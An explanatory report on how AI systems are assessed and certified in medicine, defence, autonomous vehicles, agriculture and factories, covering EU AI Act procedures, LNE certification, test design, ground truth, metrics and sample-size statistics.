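# Assessing AI systems in medicine, defence, autonomous vehicles, agriculture and industry: practice and lessons

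## Who assesses AI systems and what an assessment consists of

AI assessment means examining an artificial intelligence system, or the organisation that makes it, to establish whether the system does what its maker claims and is safe enough for its intended use. Makers routinely examine their own systems. When a system can injure people or damage property, as medical devices, self-driving cars, weapons, farm robots and factory machines can, an outside body such as a test laboratory, certification body, regulator, hospital or military test office often examines it too. The EU already used most of this procedure for lifts, toys and pressure equipment, and assessors now apply it to software that learned its behaviour from data.

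Colas, a French road-building company, went through one such assessment for an AI product called Infracare. France's national metrology and testing laboratory, the Laboratoire national de métrologie et d'essais (LNE), carried it out under its voluntary certification scheme for AI developers. The service catalogue of agrifoodTEF, an EU-funded network of test sites for farming and food, describes the steps in *Certification of AI processes by LNE*. The company applies and submits its technical documentation. LNE reviews the documents, carries out an audit, puts the file before a reading committee and decides whether to certify. Auditors return after 12 and 24 months, and the company faces a renewal audit after three years. In LNE's *Certification of processes for AI*, a Colas manager says the certificate reassured potential customers and showed them the company's expertise.

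LNE audits how a company designs, develops, evaluates and maintains its AI, which is different from testing the product. None of the steps above measures how well Infracare works.

### The vocabulary

Assessors classify an assessment by who carries it out. In a first-party assessment, the maker checks its own product. In a second-party assessment, the customer checks it, for instance a hospital that runs a program on its own X-rays before buying it. In a third-party assessment, the system is checked by a body that neither built it nor buys it. LNE was a third party for Colas. A military test office usually isn't a third party, since it belongs to the organisation that will use the weapon, though it may be quite independent of the manufacturer.

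The usual reference for the terms used in assessment is the international standard ISO/IEC 17000, and Spain's AI supervisor refers readers to it in its guide to the subject (AESIA, 2025). Testing means determining some characteristic of a thing by a set procedure, for example by feeding 2,000 recordings to a transcription program and counting the wrong words. Inspection means examining a particular item and judging, partly on professional experience, whether it meets requirements. An audit is mostly about an organisation. The auditor reads records, talks to staff and compares the findings with a list of criteria. Certification is a third party's formal statement, after a test, an inspection or an audit, that something meets stated requirements. Accreditation is a national accreditation body's formal statement, after its own checks, that an assessor is competent and impartial.

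Conformity assessment is the general term for any procedure that shows whether a product, process or organisation meets stated requirements. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, uses the term more narrowly, to mean the process of demonstrating that a high-risk AI system fulfils the Act's requirements for such systems (current wording as consolidated by the law firm Osborne Clarke in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The maker can carry out this process alone, but a "conformity assessment body" is always a third party. Such a body becomes a notified body when an EU state officially designates it to do the work that product law requires. According to AESIA, a notified body can be public or private.

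### From claim to surveillance

Assessments in every sector go through the same stages: a claim, a defined scope, a measurement or an audit, a decision, and surveillance afterwards.

The claim comes from the maker and may be about a product ("this program finds fractures on wrist X-rays") or the company ("we control how we build our AI"). The scope defines what the claim covers. For a product, it depends mainly on the intended purpose, meaning the use, users and conditions the maker says the system is meant for. Under the AI Act, the assessor finds this in the instructions for use and the technical documentation, but also in promotional and sales materials, so a claim in a brochure can add to what the maker has to prove.

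For a product, the next stage is usually to compare its results with ground truth, the answers that the assessor accepts as correct. LNE has a tool for this, Evalomatic, and another, Datomatic, for organising the data and building the baseline. The AI Act, in Osborne Clarke's consolidation, requires makers to test high-risk systems against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined beforehand, which stops them from passing a system by setting the threshold after seeing its score.

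A test report may give a system's sensitivity as 94%, but someone must still decide whether that is good enough. Often the laboratory does not make this decision. LNE, for example, presents its reports as evidence that a manufacturer can take to a notified body, which then decides whether to issue the certificate. In certification, the usual rule is that the people who decide did not carry out the audit, which is why a committee reads the file.

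Surveillance is needed because the first four stages assess a system at only one point in time. LNE's scheme includes it because AI systems can get worse in use, and its yearly audits check whether the company keeps the system within specification after deployment. Certificates that notified bodies issue under the AI Act last at most five years for AI in regulated products and four years for the Act's separate list of sensitive uses, and the notified body can extend them only after a re-assessment. If the body finds in the meantime that a system no longer meets the requirements, it must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate, unless the maker corrects the fault by a deadline the body sets.

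### What LNE does, and what its certificate leaves open

LNE has evaluated AI systems since 2008. It reports having done more than 1,500 evaluations by February 2025 in language processing, image processing and robotics (LNE, 2025). (Its certification page gives "more than 900", presumably an older figure.) The count doesn't show how many systems did well. The products evaluated include video surveillance systems, air traffic management, voice assistants and medical devices, and the language work includes machine translation and forensic voice comparison.

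Developers can buy help from LNE at nearly any stage. It can examine whether a training or test dataset is complete and representative, propose metrics, draw up an evaluation plan, measure a system's performance and robustness, audit its security, or check the developer's documents against the AI Act. It can also test robots in simulation or on physical rigs. LNE certifies companies against its own standard and against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. Because it both advises developers and certifies them, it has to manage a risk to its independence. Since January 2025, LNE has been one of the four members of INESIA, the French state's institute for evaluating AI and its security, alongside the national cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the computer science institute Inria and the digital regulation centre PEReN.

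In 2020 LNE set up a working group of developers, evaluators and users to help write its process standard, and it later put out a public call for comments. The standard covers every kind of AI function that uses machine learning, in any sector. A requirement that fits both a milking robot and a bank's document reader can't include an accuracy figure for either, and LNE states that the standard does not set requirements for the AI functions themselves.

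Suppose a company specifies that its camera must detect 90 of every 100 people who step onto a railway crossing. Before release, it tests the camera, finds that it detects 91, files the result and schedules a yearly re-test. An auditor can confirm that the company did all of this properly without determining whether 90 is enough for a railway crossing. LNE defines evaluation as verifying the system against the specifications, and the company writes the specifications. The auditor does check that the company took account of the laws and standards that apply to it, but if those don't set a detection rate, the company's own figure applies.

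Suppose a laboratory tests version 2.3 of the same camera on 5,000 labelled pictures. The laboratory learns how often that version detects people in similar pictures, and anyone can compare that rate with what a railway needs. It learns nothing about version 2.4, or about whether the company would notice if detection got worse in snow.

A process certificate is evidence about a company's habits, including how it would handle systems it hasn't built yet. It can't replace a product test, which is evidence about one version under one set of conditions, and a product test can't replace it. LNE's own presentation blurs this distinction a little by including, among the developers' needs that the certification meets, the need to guarantee the performance of their algorithms. In the customers' testimonials, the Colas manager talks of having certified the product, while two managers at the bank Crédit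 Agricole talk, accurately, of their certified project method.

When a notified body assesses an AI system under the AI Act, it examines both the maker's quality management system and the technical documentation for that system.

### Shared places to test

A small firm with a weeding robot or a triage program may have no farm or hospital ward to try it in. The EU co-funds shared ones, the Testing and Experimentation Facilities (TEFs), which the European Commission describes as large reference sites open to technology providers from across Europe. There are four networks:

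- agrifoodTEF, for agriculture and food
- TEF-Health, for healthcare
- AI-MATTERS, for manufacturing and industrial robotics
- CitCom.ai, for cities and communities, including energy and mobility

They take products at technology readiness levels 6 to 8. Level 6 means roughly that a prototype works in a realistic setting, and level 8 that the finished system has passed its tests.

Each network has a budget of 40 to 60 million euros, and the four together have more than 220 million. Half of the money comes from the Digital Europe Programme, the EU's fund for digital technology. According to the European Commission, the rest comes from other EU funds, national or regional governments and the participants' own resources. The sites are in 16 member states. LNE coordinates the French partners in three of the networks. Eligible small companies get the subsidy as a discount on LNE's price.

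A TEF gives the maker test results or a certificate, such as the LNE certificate that agrifoodTEF offers to everyone from arable farms to vineyards. It does not license anything, so the maker still has to complete whatever procedure the law prescribes. Defence has no TEF, and road vehicles are covered only through CitCom.ai's mobility work.

### The AI Act: which systems need an outside assessor

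The AI Act reserves its heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems, and a system can enter that class by two routes.

Under the product route, an AI system is high-risk if it is a product that EU product law covers, or a safety component of one, and that law requires a third-party conformity assessment of the product. A safety component is one that is meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure would endanger them. Software that only adds convenience, or only checks quality where safety is not at stake, does not count.

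A system can also be classed as high-risk because of how it is used. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice. A listed system is exempt from the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task. The maker decides whether the exemption applies, but must document that decision and register the system. A listed system that profiles people cannot be exempted.

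For high-risk systems in seven of the eight areas in Annex III, the Act prescribes "internal control", a first-party procedure that doesn't involve a notified body. The maker verifies that its quality management system meets the Act, examines its technical documentation against the requirements, and verifies that the development process and the plan for monitoring the system in use match that documentation. Then it signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE marking, which AESIA calls an indicator of conformity "but not a test". If a notified body took part in the procedure, its identification number follows the CE marking, so a buyer can tell whether an outsider was involved.

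Biometrics is the exception in Annex III. The maker of a biometric system may choose between internal control and assessment by a notified body, but only if it has applied harmonised standards, or common specifications that the Commission can adopt when standards are missing. If neither exists, or if the maker has applied a standard only in part, a notified body must assess the system.

Products follow the procedure in their own law, with the AI requirements added to it. This route covers only products that require third-party assessment, but some makers can still assess themselves, because certain product laws require an outside assessor by default and exempt makers who follow harmonised standards in full. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act, confirms that makers keep this option when the product contains high-risk AI, provided they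 have also applied standards or common specifications that cover all of the Act's requirements for the AI.

This arrangement covers medical devices but not motor vehicles, farm tractors, aircraft or, since the amendment, machinery. Most of the AI Act does not apply directly to these other products, and EU legislators are to write equivalent requirements into each sector's own rules.

The Act does not apply to AI sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is an army or a private contractor. Drones and image-recognition software often have civilian buyers too, and the Act still covers those civilian sales.

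Notified bodies also have to show that they understand the technology, and long experience with other products, such as pressure vessels, doesn't qualify them to assess a language model. The amendment introduced a list of codes that they must use when they apply for designation, with separate codes for AI that processes images, text or structured data, for generative AI, and for emerging kinds such as agents.

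### Dates and missing standards

The Act's rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and these rules were due to apply to the uses in Annex III from 2 August 2026 and to AI in regulated products a year later. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of 8 July 2026, published on 24 July, postponed the start to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for products. A type of system already lawfully on the market by the relevant date stays exempt until its maker changes the design significantly, but makers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

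The legislators said they agreed to the delay mainly because the standards and the national authorities were late. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline with updates to October 2026, the Commission asked the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 to deliver the standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025.

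A harmonised standard is worth waiting for because of its legal effect. The Commission reviews a finished standard and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal, as it explained in a reply that the European Ombudsman reproduces. A maker who follows the standard is then presumed to meet the corresponding part of the law. The first such standard for the AI Act is EN 18286, on quality management for organisations that provide AI systems. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication on 30 July. It gained legal effect on 14 October, when the Commission's decision citing it appeared in the Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

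In October 2026 only one of the standards existed, and the others were still in development. It is a process standard, so a maker that follows it can presume that its quality management is in order, but has no harmonised standard for its system's accuracy, robustness or data. Makers of biometric systems and makers of products who want to do their own assessment need standards or common specifications for those requirements. Until these exist, they need a notified body.

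Existing certificates don't fill the gap. According to Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, the Commission's AI Office indicated in May 2024 that ISO/IEC 42001 did not fully match the final Act, so a certificate against it creates no presumption of conformity. LNE's own process certificate doesn't create one either, though it may help a company get its documents in order. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), dated 27 November, reports that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called on the Commission to make the development of EU AI standards more transparent.

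The division of labour in each sector depends at least as much on its own law and customs as on the AI Act.

| Sector | Who assesses | What they assess | Who decides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medicine | Notified bodies (EU) or the Food and Drug Administration (US); hospitals as buyers | The device and its maker's quality system; later, results on a hospital's own patients | The notified body or regulator on sale; the hospital on use |
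| Defence | Military test offices, sometimes outside laboratories | The system in trials, including with its operators | The armed forces or the defence ministry |
| Autonomous vehicles | Approval authorities and the test bodies they designate (EU) | The vehicle, the safety case and the maker's safety management system | The national approval authority (EU) |
| Agriculture and food | Makers; agrifoodTEF sites and laboratories on request | Robots and software in fields, barns and processing lines | The maker on sale, for most products; the farmer or processor on use |
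| Factories | Makers; notified bodies for some safety functions | The machine's safety functions; separately, how well a system spots defects | The maker or notified body on sale; the factory operator on use |

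## Defining the task and the correct answers before testing

Before testing an AI system in any of these sectors, assessors have to turn the maker's claim into a task with right and wrong answers. "Finds lung cancer on chest X-rays" is too vague because it doesn't specify whose X-rays these are (smokers at a screening session, or people whose family doctor sent them in with a cough), which machine took them, or whether an alarm means cancer or just a shadow that needs a CT scan. A program could do well under one interpretation of the claim and badly under another.

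### Setting the boundaries

For a medical device, the assessor starts from the intended purpose and adds technical conditions. In *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*, Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023) mention the specification of the X-ray machine, the instructions for positioning patients and the patients' ethnicity.

The equivalent for an automated vehicle is its operational design domain (ODD), the roads, weather, traffic and other conditions in which it is meant to work. *Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models* (2024) gives an example of an input that is obviously outside any such domain: a picture taken in complete darkness, in which nobody expects a program to recognise people. A pedestrian at dusk in drizzle is harder to classify, so the ODD has to specify whether the vehicle must handle those conditions.

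Military testers start from the mission. The US Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) has them break down both the mission and the system and build tests from the parts. The department's *T&E of AI-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) adds that they should map the model's scores to measures of mission performance. For example, a drone's software might find 95% of the vehicles in a set of pictures, but a commander wants to know how often the crew gets a correct location in time to use it.

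For a weeding robot, the domain is a crop at a certain growth stage. Maize seedlings stand clear of the weeds for a few weeks, then the leaves overlap and the detection task changes. LNE's *Evaluating artificial intelligence* describes the ROSE Challenge, a French competition planned for 2018 to 2022, in which robots had to weed between crop plants in the same row, in maize, sunflower and vegetables. The organisers scored the whole process, from detecting a weed to removing it.

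The maker usually proposes the boundaries and has a reason to draw them narrowly. LNE warns that developers will be tempted to limit an evaluation to the cases that look most convincing, and recommends independent evaluation, which it sells. Auditors at the certification company TÜV Austria have also seen boundaries drawn too widely. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025) describes makers who trained and tested a system meant for all of Europe only on data from Germany, Austria and Switzerland.

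Schweighofer and colleagues ask for a description that covers the use and operating conditions, the technical requirements for the inputs, and the procedure for drawing test cases. The procedure is needed because a list of conditions does not show how often each one occurs.

### Drawing the test cases

Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, shows why the frequencies of different cases matter with an imaginary program that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Its maker has promised 90% accuracy. One tester picks 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures 94%. Another picks 100 cats and 900 dogs and measures 86%. The program therefore passes the first test and fails the second, although both testers worked carefully. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, and with that mix the program would score 90.7%.

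A test set should therefore be complete, covering the relevant combinations of conditions, and representative, containing them in the right proportions. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) links both properties to the objectives of EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency.

A test sample that matches the proportions found in real use can still hide a failure. Schweighofer and colleagues imagine a program that looks for scratches on painted metal parts, 80% of them blue and 20% red. On a random sample from production, it could reach 80% accuracy by judging every blue part correctly and every red part wrongly. If the assessor tests equal numbers of each colour, an overall accuracy of 80% requires at least 60% on the red parts, but the overall figure no longer predicts how many mistakes the factory will see in a day. With either method,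 the score means little unless the report explains how the assessor selected the cases.

### Where the correct answers come from

Somebody then has to attach a correct answer to each case. For speech transcription, a human annotator writes out the recording. LNE computes a word error rate, which counts the words the program got wrong, left out or added.

Annotators disagree, and their raw rate of agreement overstates their consistency because some agreement happens by chance. Suppose two radiologists each mark 10% of X-rays as suspicious. If they did so at random, they would still agree on 82% of the images, nearly all of which both had left unmarked. Cohen's kappa, one of the metrics for AI in radiology listed in *ESR Essentials* (Klontzas, Groot Lipman and colleagues, 2025), corrects for chance agreement. If the two radiologists agree on 90% of the images, their kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) /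 (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement. For disputed images, the assessor can ask a third reader to decide, take a majority vote or drop the images from the test. Dropping them makes the test easier, since people tend to disagree about the hard cases.

A biopsy is among the best forms of ground truth in medicine, because a pathologist examines the tissue itself. But doctors don't take biopsies from people who seem healthy, so healthy cases need other evidence. *Can AI substitute the first reader in chest radiograph screening?* used 5,784 normal examinations of people with at least two years of negative follow-up. Its suspicious cases came from examinations that the screening service's usual double reading had flagged, so the test could not include a tumour that both human readers had missed.

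A panel of radiologists who look at the same X-ray as the program provides weaker evidence than a CT scan, because the panel also misses whatever the X-ray doesn't show. In *Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography*, radiologists confirmed 3,573 abnormalities on CT scans but could see only 1,981 of them (55.4%) on the matching X-rays. The study calculated sensitivity, the share of true cases that a program finds, using only the visible abnormalities. This is fair to the program, but a program that found all of these and no others would score 100% by this count and 55% against the CT scans.

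*Evaluating the Diagnostic Accuracy of an Artificial Intelligence Tool for Pulmonary Abnormalities* used language models and text-matching rules to extract its correct answers from radiologists' written reports. With this method, both radiologists' mistakes and extraction errors can be recorded as correct answers.

Outside medicine, the correct answer is sometimes a physical quantity. A surveyor can measure a post's position with a small, known error, and the assessor can compare that measurement with the position a vehicle's software gives. Anyone can recount the plants in a plot, though people need the same rule for whether to count a seedling that a slug has bitten off.

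### Keeping the test away from the developers

If developers have seen the test cases, a high score may show only that the program learned those cases. DoD (2024), in its manual for operational tests of AI-enabled systems, separates four kinds of dataset. Developers use training data to build the model and validation data to tune it. They share the test data with the testers, who keep a fourth set, the independent test set, to themselves. This set shares no cases with the others, should represent real operations, and includes new conditions and possibly faulty inputs.

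Answers can leak to a model by accident. Schweighofer and colleagues describe a well-known study on detecting pneumonia, whose first version randomly divided 112,120 X-rays from 30,805 patients into training and validation sets. The same patients appeared in both, and the model had memorised features of individual patients. When the researchers later kept each patient's images together, performance fell. In another of their examples, recordings of different bird species come from sources that compress audio differently, so a program can learn to recognise the compression instead of the birds. Leakage also occurs when developers scale or clean all the data before splitting it, or put frames from one video in both sets.

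An assessor can search for duplicates across the training and test sets, and for a single input that predicts the answer almost by itself. Tools that show which part of an image drove a decision sometimes help. A suspiciously high score is a reason to search.

### Turning results into metrics

With a labelled test set, the assessor can classify every output of a yes-or-no program as a true alarm, a false alarm, a missed case or a correct all-clear. Sensitivity is the number of true alarms divided by the number of real cases. Specificity is the number of correct all-clears divided by the number of non-cases. Neither measure depends directly on how common the condition is.

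A doctor with an alarm on the screen needs a different number, the positive predictive value (also called precision), which is the share of alarms that are true. It does depend on prevalence, the share of people tested who have the condition:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

This example uses 10,000 people, a prevalence of 1.4%, a sensitivity of 78% and a specificity of 90%. The prevalence and sensitivity are realistic. In a comparison of seven commercial programs on chest X-rays, 1.4% of the patients had lung cancer (Applied Radiation Oncology, *Study Highlights Variability in AI Software for Lung Cancer Detection*, 2026) and the highest sensitivity was 77.8% (Hall, *Comparative Radiology Study Reveals ‘Significant Variability’ with AI CXR Software*, 2026). The specificity is an assumption.

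| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alarm | 109 | 986 | 1,095 |
| No alarm | 31 | 8,874 | 8,905 |
| Total | 140 | 9,860 | 10,000 |

Only 109 of the 1,095 alarms are true, about 10%. The rest are false alarms, which are numerous because the program wrongly flags a small share of a very large group, the people without cancer. Of the all-clears, 99.7% are correct (the negative predictive value), but 31 people with cancer also receive one. Accuracy, the share of all outputs that are right, is 90%, lower than the 98.6% a program would reach by never raising an alarm.

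If half of the people tested had cancer, 89% of the same program's alarms would be true. Klontzas and colleagues note that studies submitted for regulatory approval commonly have a prevalence near 50%, mainly to keep the samples small. They describe a program that finds blood clots in the lungs with a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 95%, which regulators had cleared in both Europe and the United States. In a hospital where 3% of patients have such a clot, 63% of its alarms would be false. Even 1.4% may be high for chest X-rays that British family doctors request, because the trial in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* found lung cancer in 0.6% of 93,326 images. At that rate, fewer than 5% of the cancer program's alarms would be true.

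Most programs produce a score between 0 and 1, and someone sets the threshold above which a score counts as an alarm. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but more missed cases. The area under the ROC curve summarises all thresholds as the chance that a random real case scores higher than a random non-case. Klontzas and colleagues caution that a change in this number has little direct clinical meaning, since a hospital runs the program at one threshold.

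When a program has to locate something, such as a tumour, a weed or a scratch, the assessor must also decide what counts as a hit. A common measure is the area where the program's box and the reference box overlap, divided by the total area they cover. Radiology studies typically count a hit when this ratio is above 0.1 or 0.5, depending on the task, so the same program can have two quite different sensitivities.

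### What metrology asks for

Metrology, the science of measurement, requires more than a formula and a table to support a number. A laboratory that weighs a machine part reports the result in a shared unit, using a scale it has calibrated by comparing the scale's readings with a reference standard. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) defines a result as traceable if an unbroken chain of calibrations, with an uncertainty at each step, links it to a recognised standard.

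Delaborde, head of AI evaluation at LNE, raises open questions about nearly all of these requirements in *IA en métrologie et métrologie pour l’IA*. They include which units and reference metrics to use, how a laboratory should calibrate a simulator that it uses as a test bench, which reference methods results should trace back to, and which factors influence them.

A sensitivity of 90% on one hospital's X-rays is a different quantity from 90% on another's, and there is no standard collection of X-rays for calibrating both. Statistical methods can estimate the uncertainty from testing a limited number of cases, but not the uncertainty from wrong labels or from a test set that misses part of the domain. Testing more cases fixes neither problem. For example, if one overcautious radiologist labels ten thousand X-rays, the resulting score will be very precise but measured against wrong answers.

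AI testing does better on repeatability. Avrin (2023), in *Artificial intelligence evaluation*, calls for repeatable measurements in reproducible test environments, which a laboratory can usually arrange for a fixed version of a program and a fixed set of files. But *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes current ways of measuring AI risk as generally lacking standardisation, repeatability and precision. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (2026) argues that clinical AI should meet the same standard as other instruments, which are all calibrated before they enter a clinic. This is reasonable, but it depends on the reference standards that Delaborde finds missing.

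### The argument for random sampling

Nessler and colleagues wrote their position paper while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act, and they thought the draft required a great deal of documentation but no testable quality. They argue that nobody can predict from the training procedure how a large neural network will behave, and that it may fail on an input that lies among others it handles properly. Any claim about its behaviour therefore has to be statistical, like a claim about how well a drug works. A success rate from a test carries over to later use only if the test cases are independent random draws from the domain of use and nothing about them has reached the training process, whether through the data or through what the engineers know.

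From this they derive three requirements: the domain must be defined precisely enough to draw random cases from it, minimum performance levels must follow from a risk analysis, and those levels must be tested statistically on fresh cases. They call a system that meets these requirements functionally trustworthy. They consider human oversight, logging and protection against attacks important but secondary.

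Some of the consequences are awkward for regulators. They argue that calling a test set "sufficiently representative" is meaningless unless the assessor drew it at random from a defined distribution after training had ended. A fixed official test set for certification would be a mistake, because a set that valuable would eventually influence training. They also consider rules on the composition of training data futile, because only testing the finished model can show whether it is accurate or fair.

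Doms works for TÜV Austria, which sells a certificate based on these principles, so the paper has a conflict of interest, but its statistical core is sound. *Available Guardrails* (2026) illustrates what can happen when the domain changes, using programs that answer only when they are confident enough. Its formal guarantees hold only for the mix of requests used in certification. When requests outside the program's scope rose to 30% of the total, precision fell to 75%. Reweighting for the new mix restored precision to about 94%, but the program then answered fewer than half of the requests.

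### Environments that are hard to sample

Nobody has a list of everything that can happen on a city street, with frequencies, from which to draw test cases at random. Nessler and colleagues concede that no formal definition of the distribution exists for any realistic application. They accept a description in words, provided it is clear enough that well-informed outsiders understand it in the same way. Schweighofer and colleagues refer to the understanding of an "average informed user", a concept they compare to the average consumer in product liability cases. The guarantee is therefore weaker than it sounds, because two honest assessors can interpret the same description differently, as in the example of the two testers with cats and dogs.

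Wiesbrock thinks that engineers can model even a complex, open domain, and demonstrates the method for automatic trains. The engineers specify how often each condition occurs and how conditions depend on one another (for example, temperature depends on the season), and an algorithm computes how often combinations of conditions occur. The results are only as accurate as the frequencies the engineers specify. Checking the specified frequencies against reality is still at an early stage. *Coverage-Driven Verification* notes that a demonstration by EASA and the aerospace company Collins tested representativeness on only one simple feature.

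Rare events are harder to cover, because a situation that arises once in a million encounters has only about a 1% chance of appearing in a random sample of 10,000. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that if there are very many kinds of rare trigger, finding enough of them before release may be too expensive. Nessler and colleagues allow assessors to draw more cases from critical regions and correct for this mathematically, but the assessors have to know where those regions are. Physics predicts that aircraft will have trouble near the speed of sound, but for most machine learning, according to DoD's guidebook on AI-enabled systems, no theory predicts where performance will suddenly drop, and the weak spots can lie anywhere in the domain. The guidebook therefore suggests separate methods for testing average performance and worst-case performance, with testers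 actively searching for failures in the worst-case tests. Nessler and colleagues acknowledge that random sampling doesn't cover deliberate attacks either.

This is why assessors also audit how a system was developed. Under *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue of requirements for AI assessments, developers should, where possible, measure how well their data cover the domain. Where such a check can never be conclusive, they need a plan for handling new situations, such as logging them in operation. In addition to running the statistical test, TÜV Austria's auditors examine the development team's competence, the data collection, the modelling and the monitoring after release.

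An audit can show whether the developers searched for rare hazards, but it can't supply the missing failure rate. How much an assessment must rely on the audit depends on the domain. For detecting scratches on parts from one type of machine, a random sample can give a buyer most of the information they need. On city streets, a random sample measures ordinary driving well but provides little information about the rare situations that kill people.

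## How many cases, miles or hours a test needs

Once the domain is defined, the assessor has to decide how many cases to draw from it. A few dozen are enough to expose a system that fails one time in five. To show that an autonomous car kills people no more often than human drivers do, testers would need hundreds of millions of miles, even under optimistic assumptions.

### What a record without failures proves

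Suppose an army fires a guided missile thirty times and it works every time. If each firing fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n firings without a failure is (1 − p)^n. A missile with a failure rate of 1% would get through thirty firings 74% of the time, and one with a rate of 5% would still do so 21% of the time, so the clean record hardly distinguishes between them. By convention, testers rule out only those failure rates that would produce such a record less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 gives the upper limit:

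p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

If thirty firings produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is 9.5%. A shortcut for estimating this limit is 3/n, where n is the number of trials. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very close to −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the shortcut to surgeons, some of whom were reporting no deaths or even no complications from keyhole operations.

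The 95% means that a tester who always calculates the limit this way will set it too low in at most one test in twenty. Concluding that there is a 95% probability that this particular missile fails less than 9.5% of the time requires a further assumption about how reliable the missile was likely to be before anyone fired it.

The same formula applies in all five sectors (the missile, X-ray and robot records are invented):

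| Sector | Record without failure | Failure rate still possible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defence | 30 live firings | 9.5% of firings |
| Medicine | 50 cancers, none missed | 5.8% of cancers |
| Agriculture | 300 approaches to a dummy in a field robot's path | 1% of approaches |
| Autonomous vehicles | 275 million miles without a death | 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles |
| Factories | 3 million hours without a dangerous failure | 1 per million hours |

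The vehicle figure comes from *Driving to Safety*, a report by Kalra and Paddock (2016) for the research organisation RAND. They used the American death rate of 2013 as the benchmark. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover the distance, and a test that allows for one death would need about 435 million miles. Testing for more frequent events takes far fewer miles. In two months (3.9 million miles), the same fleet could show that it matches the human rate of reported injuries, provided it had none. Doing the same for reported crashes would take one month (1.6 million miles), again provided it had none.

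A factory safety function that stops a robot arm when somebody comes near might have a limit of one dangerous failure per million hours. Testing it for three million hours on one machine would take about 340 years. A tester could run 340 machines for one year instead, but only if the failure rate doesn't change with age, because a year of testing new machines would miss a part that wears out in its sixth year. For conventional electronics, engineers can calculate such rates from the known failure rates of the components, but nobody has comparable figures for the parts of a neural network.

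### When some cases fail

Most tests produce some failures, and the true failure rate is then estimated as a range. In the comparison of seven commercial chest X-ray programs, the most sensitive one found 56 of 72 lung cancers, or 78%. The standard error of a proportion is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 4.9 percentage points here. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction gives a 95% confidence interval of 68% to 87%. The Wilson interval, which works better in small samples, runs from 67% to 86%. The program's true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about one cancer in seven to one in three.

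The textbook formula and the Wilson interval nearly agree here, but they differ when a system gets everything right. For 20 correct answers out of 20, the textbook formula gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that the system is certain to be perfect, while the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests of systems whose true accuracy they knew. With 100 cases, the usual 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, and smaller tests did worse. They recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one. Their paper is about language models, but the same arithmetic applies to systems that read X-rays.

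Sensitivity is measured only on patients with cancer, so a hospital with a prevalence of 1.4% has to collect about 5,100 X-rays to get 72 cancers. The healthy patients among them are enough to estimate specificity to within a percentage point, but the 72 cancers give only a rough estimate of sensitivity. Precision improves only with the square root of the number of cases. To estimate sensitivity to within 5 percentage points, the hospital would need about 270 cancers and 19,000 X-rays, and to estimate it to within 2 points, about 1,660 cancers and nearly 120,000 X-rays.

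For rare events, the precision of an estimated failure rate depends on how many failures the tester observes. With x failures, the relative uncertainty of the rate is about 1.96/√x, so estimating it to within 20% takes 96 failures. A fleet that kills people at the same rate as human drivers would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to produce 96 deaths, which Kalra and Paddock calculate would take their 100 cars 400 years.

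### What breaks the simple formulas

All these figures assume that every case adds independent information. Suppose a tester checks a weeding robot on 200 plants in each of ten fields. Plants in one field share the same soil, light and weeds, so if the robot damages one of them, it is more likely to damage others. The equivalent number of independent cases can be estimated as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ), where n is the total number of cases, m is the number per cluster (here, a field) and ρ is the correlation between outcomes within a cluster. With a ρ of only 0.05, the 2,000 plants are equivalent to about 183 independent ones. Checking 18,000 more plants in the same ten fields would raise that number to 198, while checking just 200 plants in an eleventh field instead would raise it to 201.

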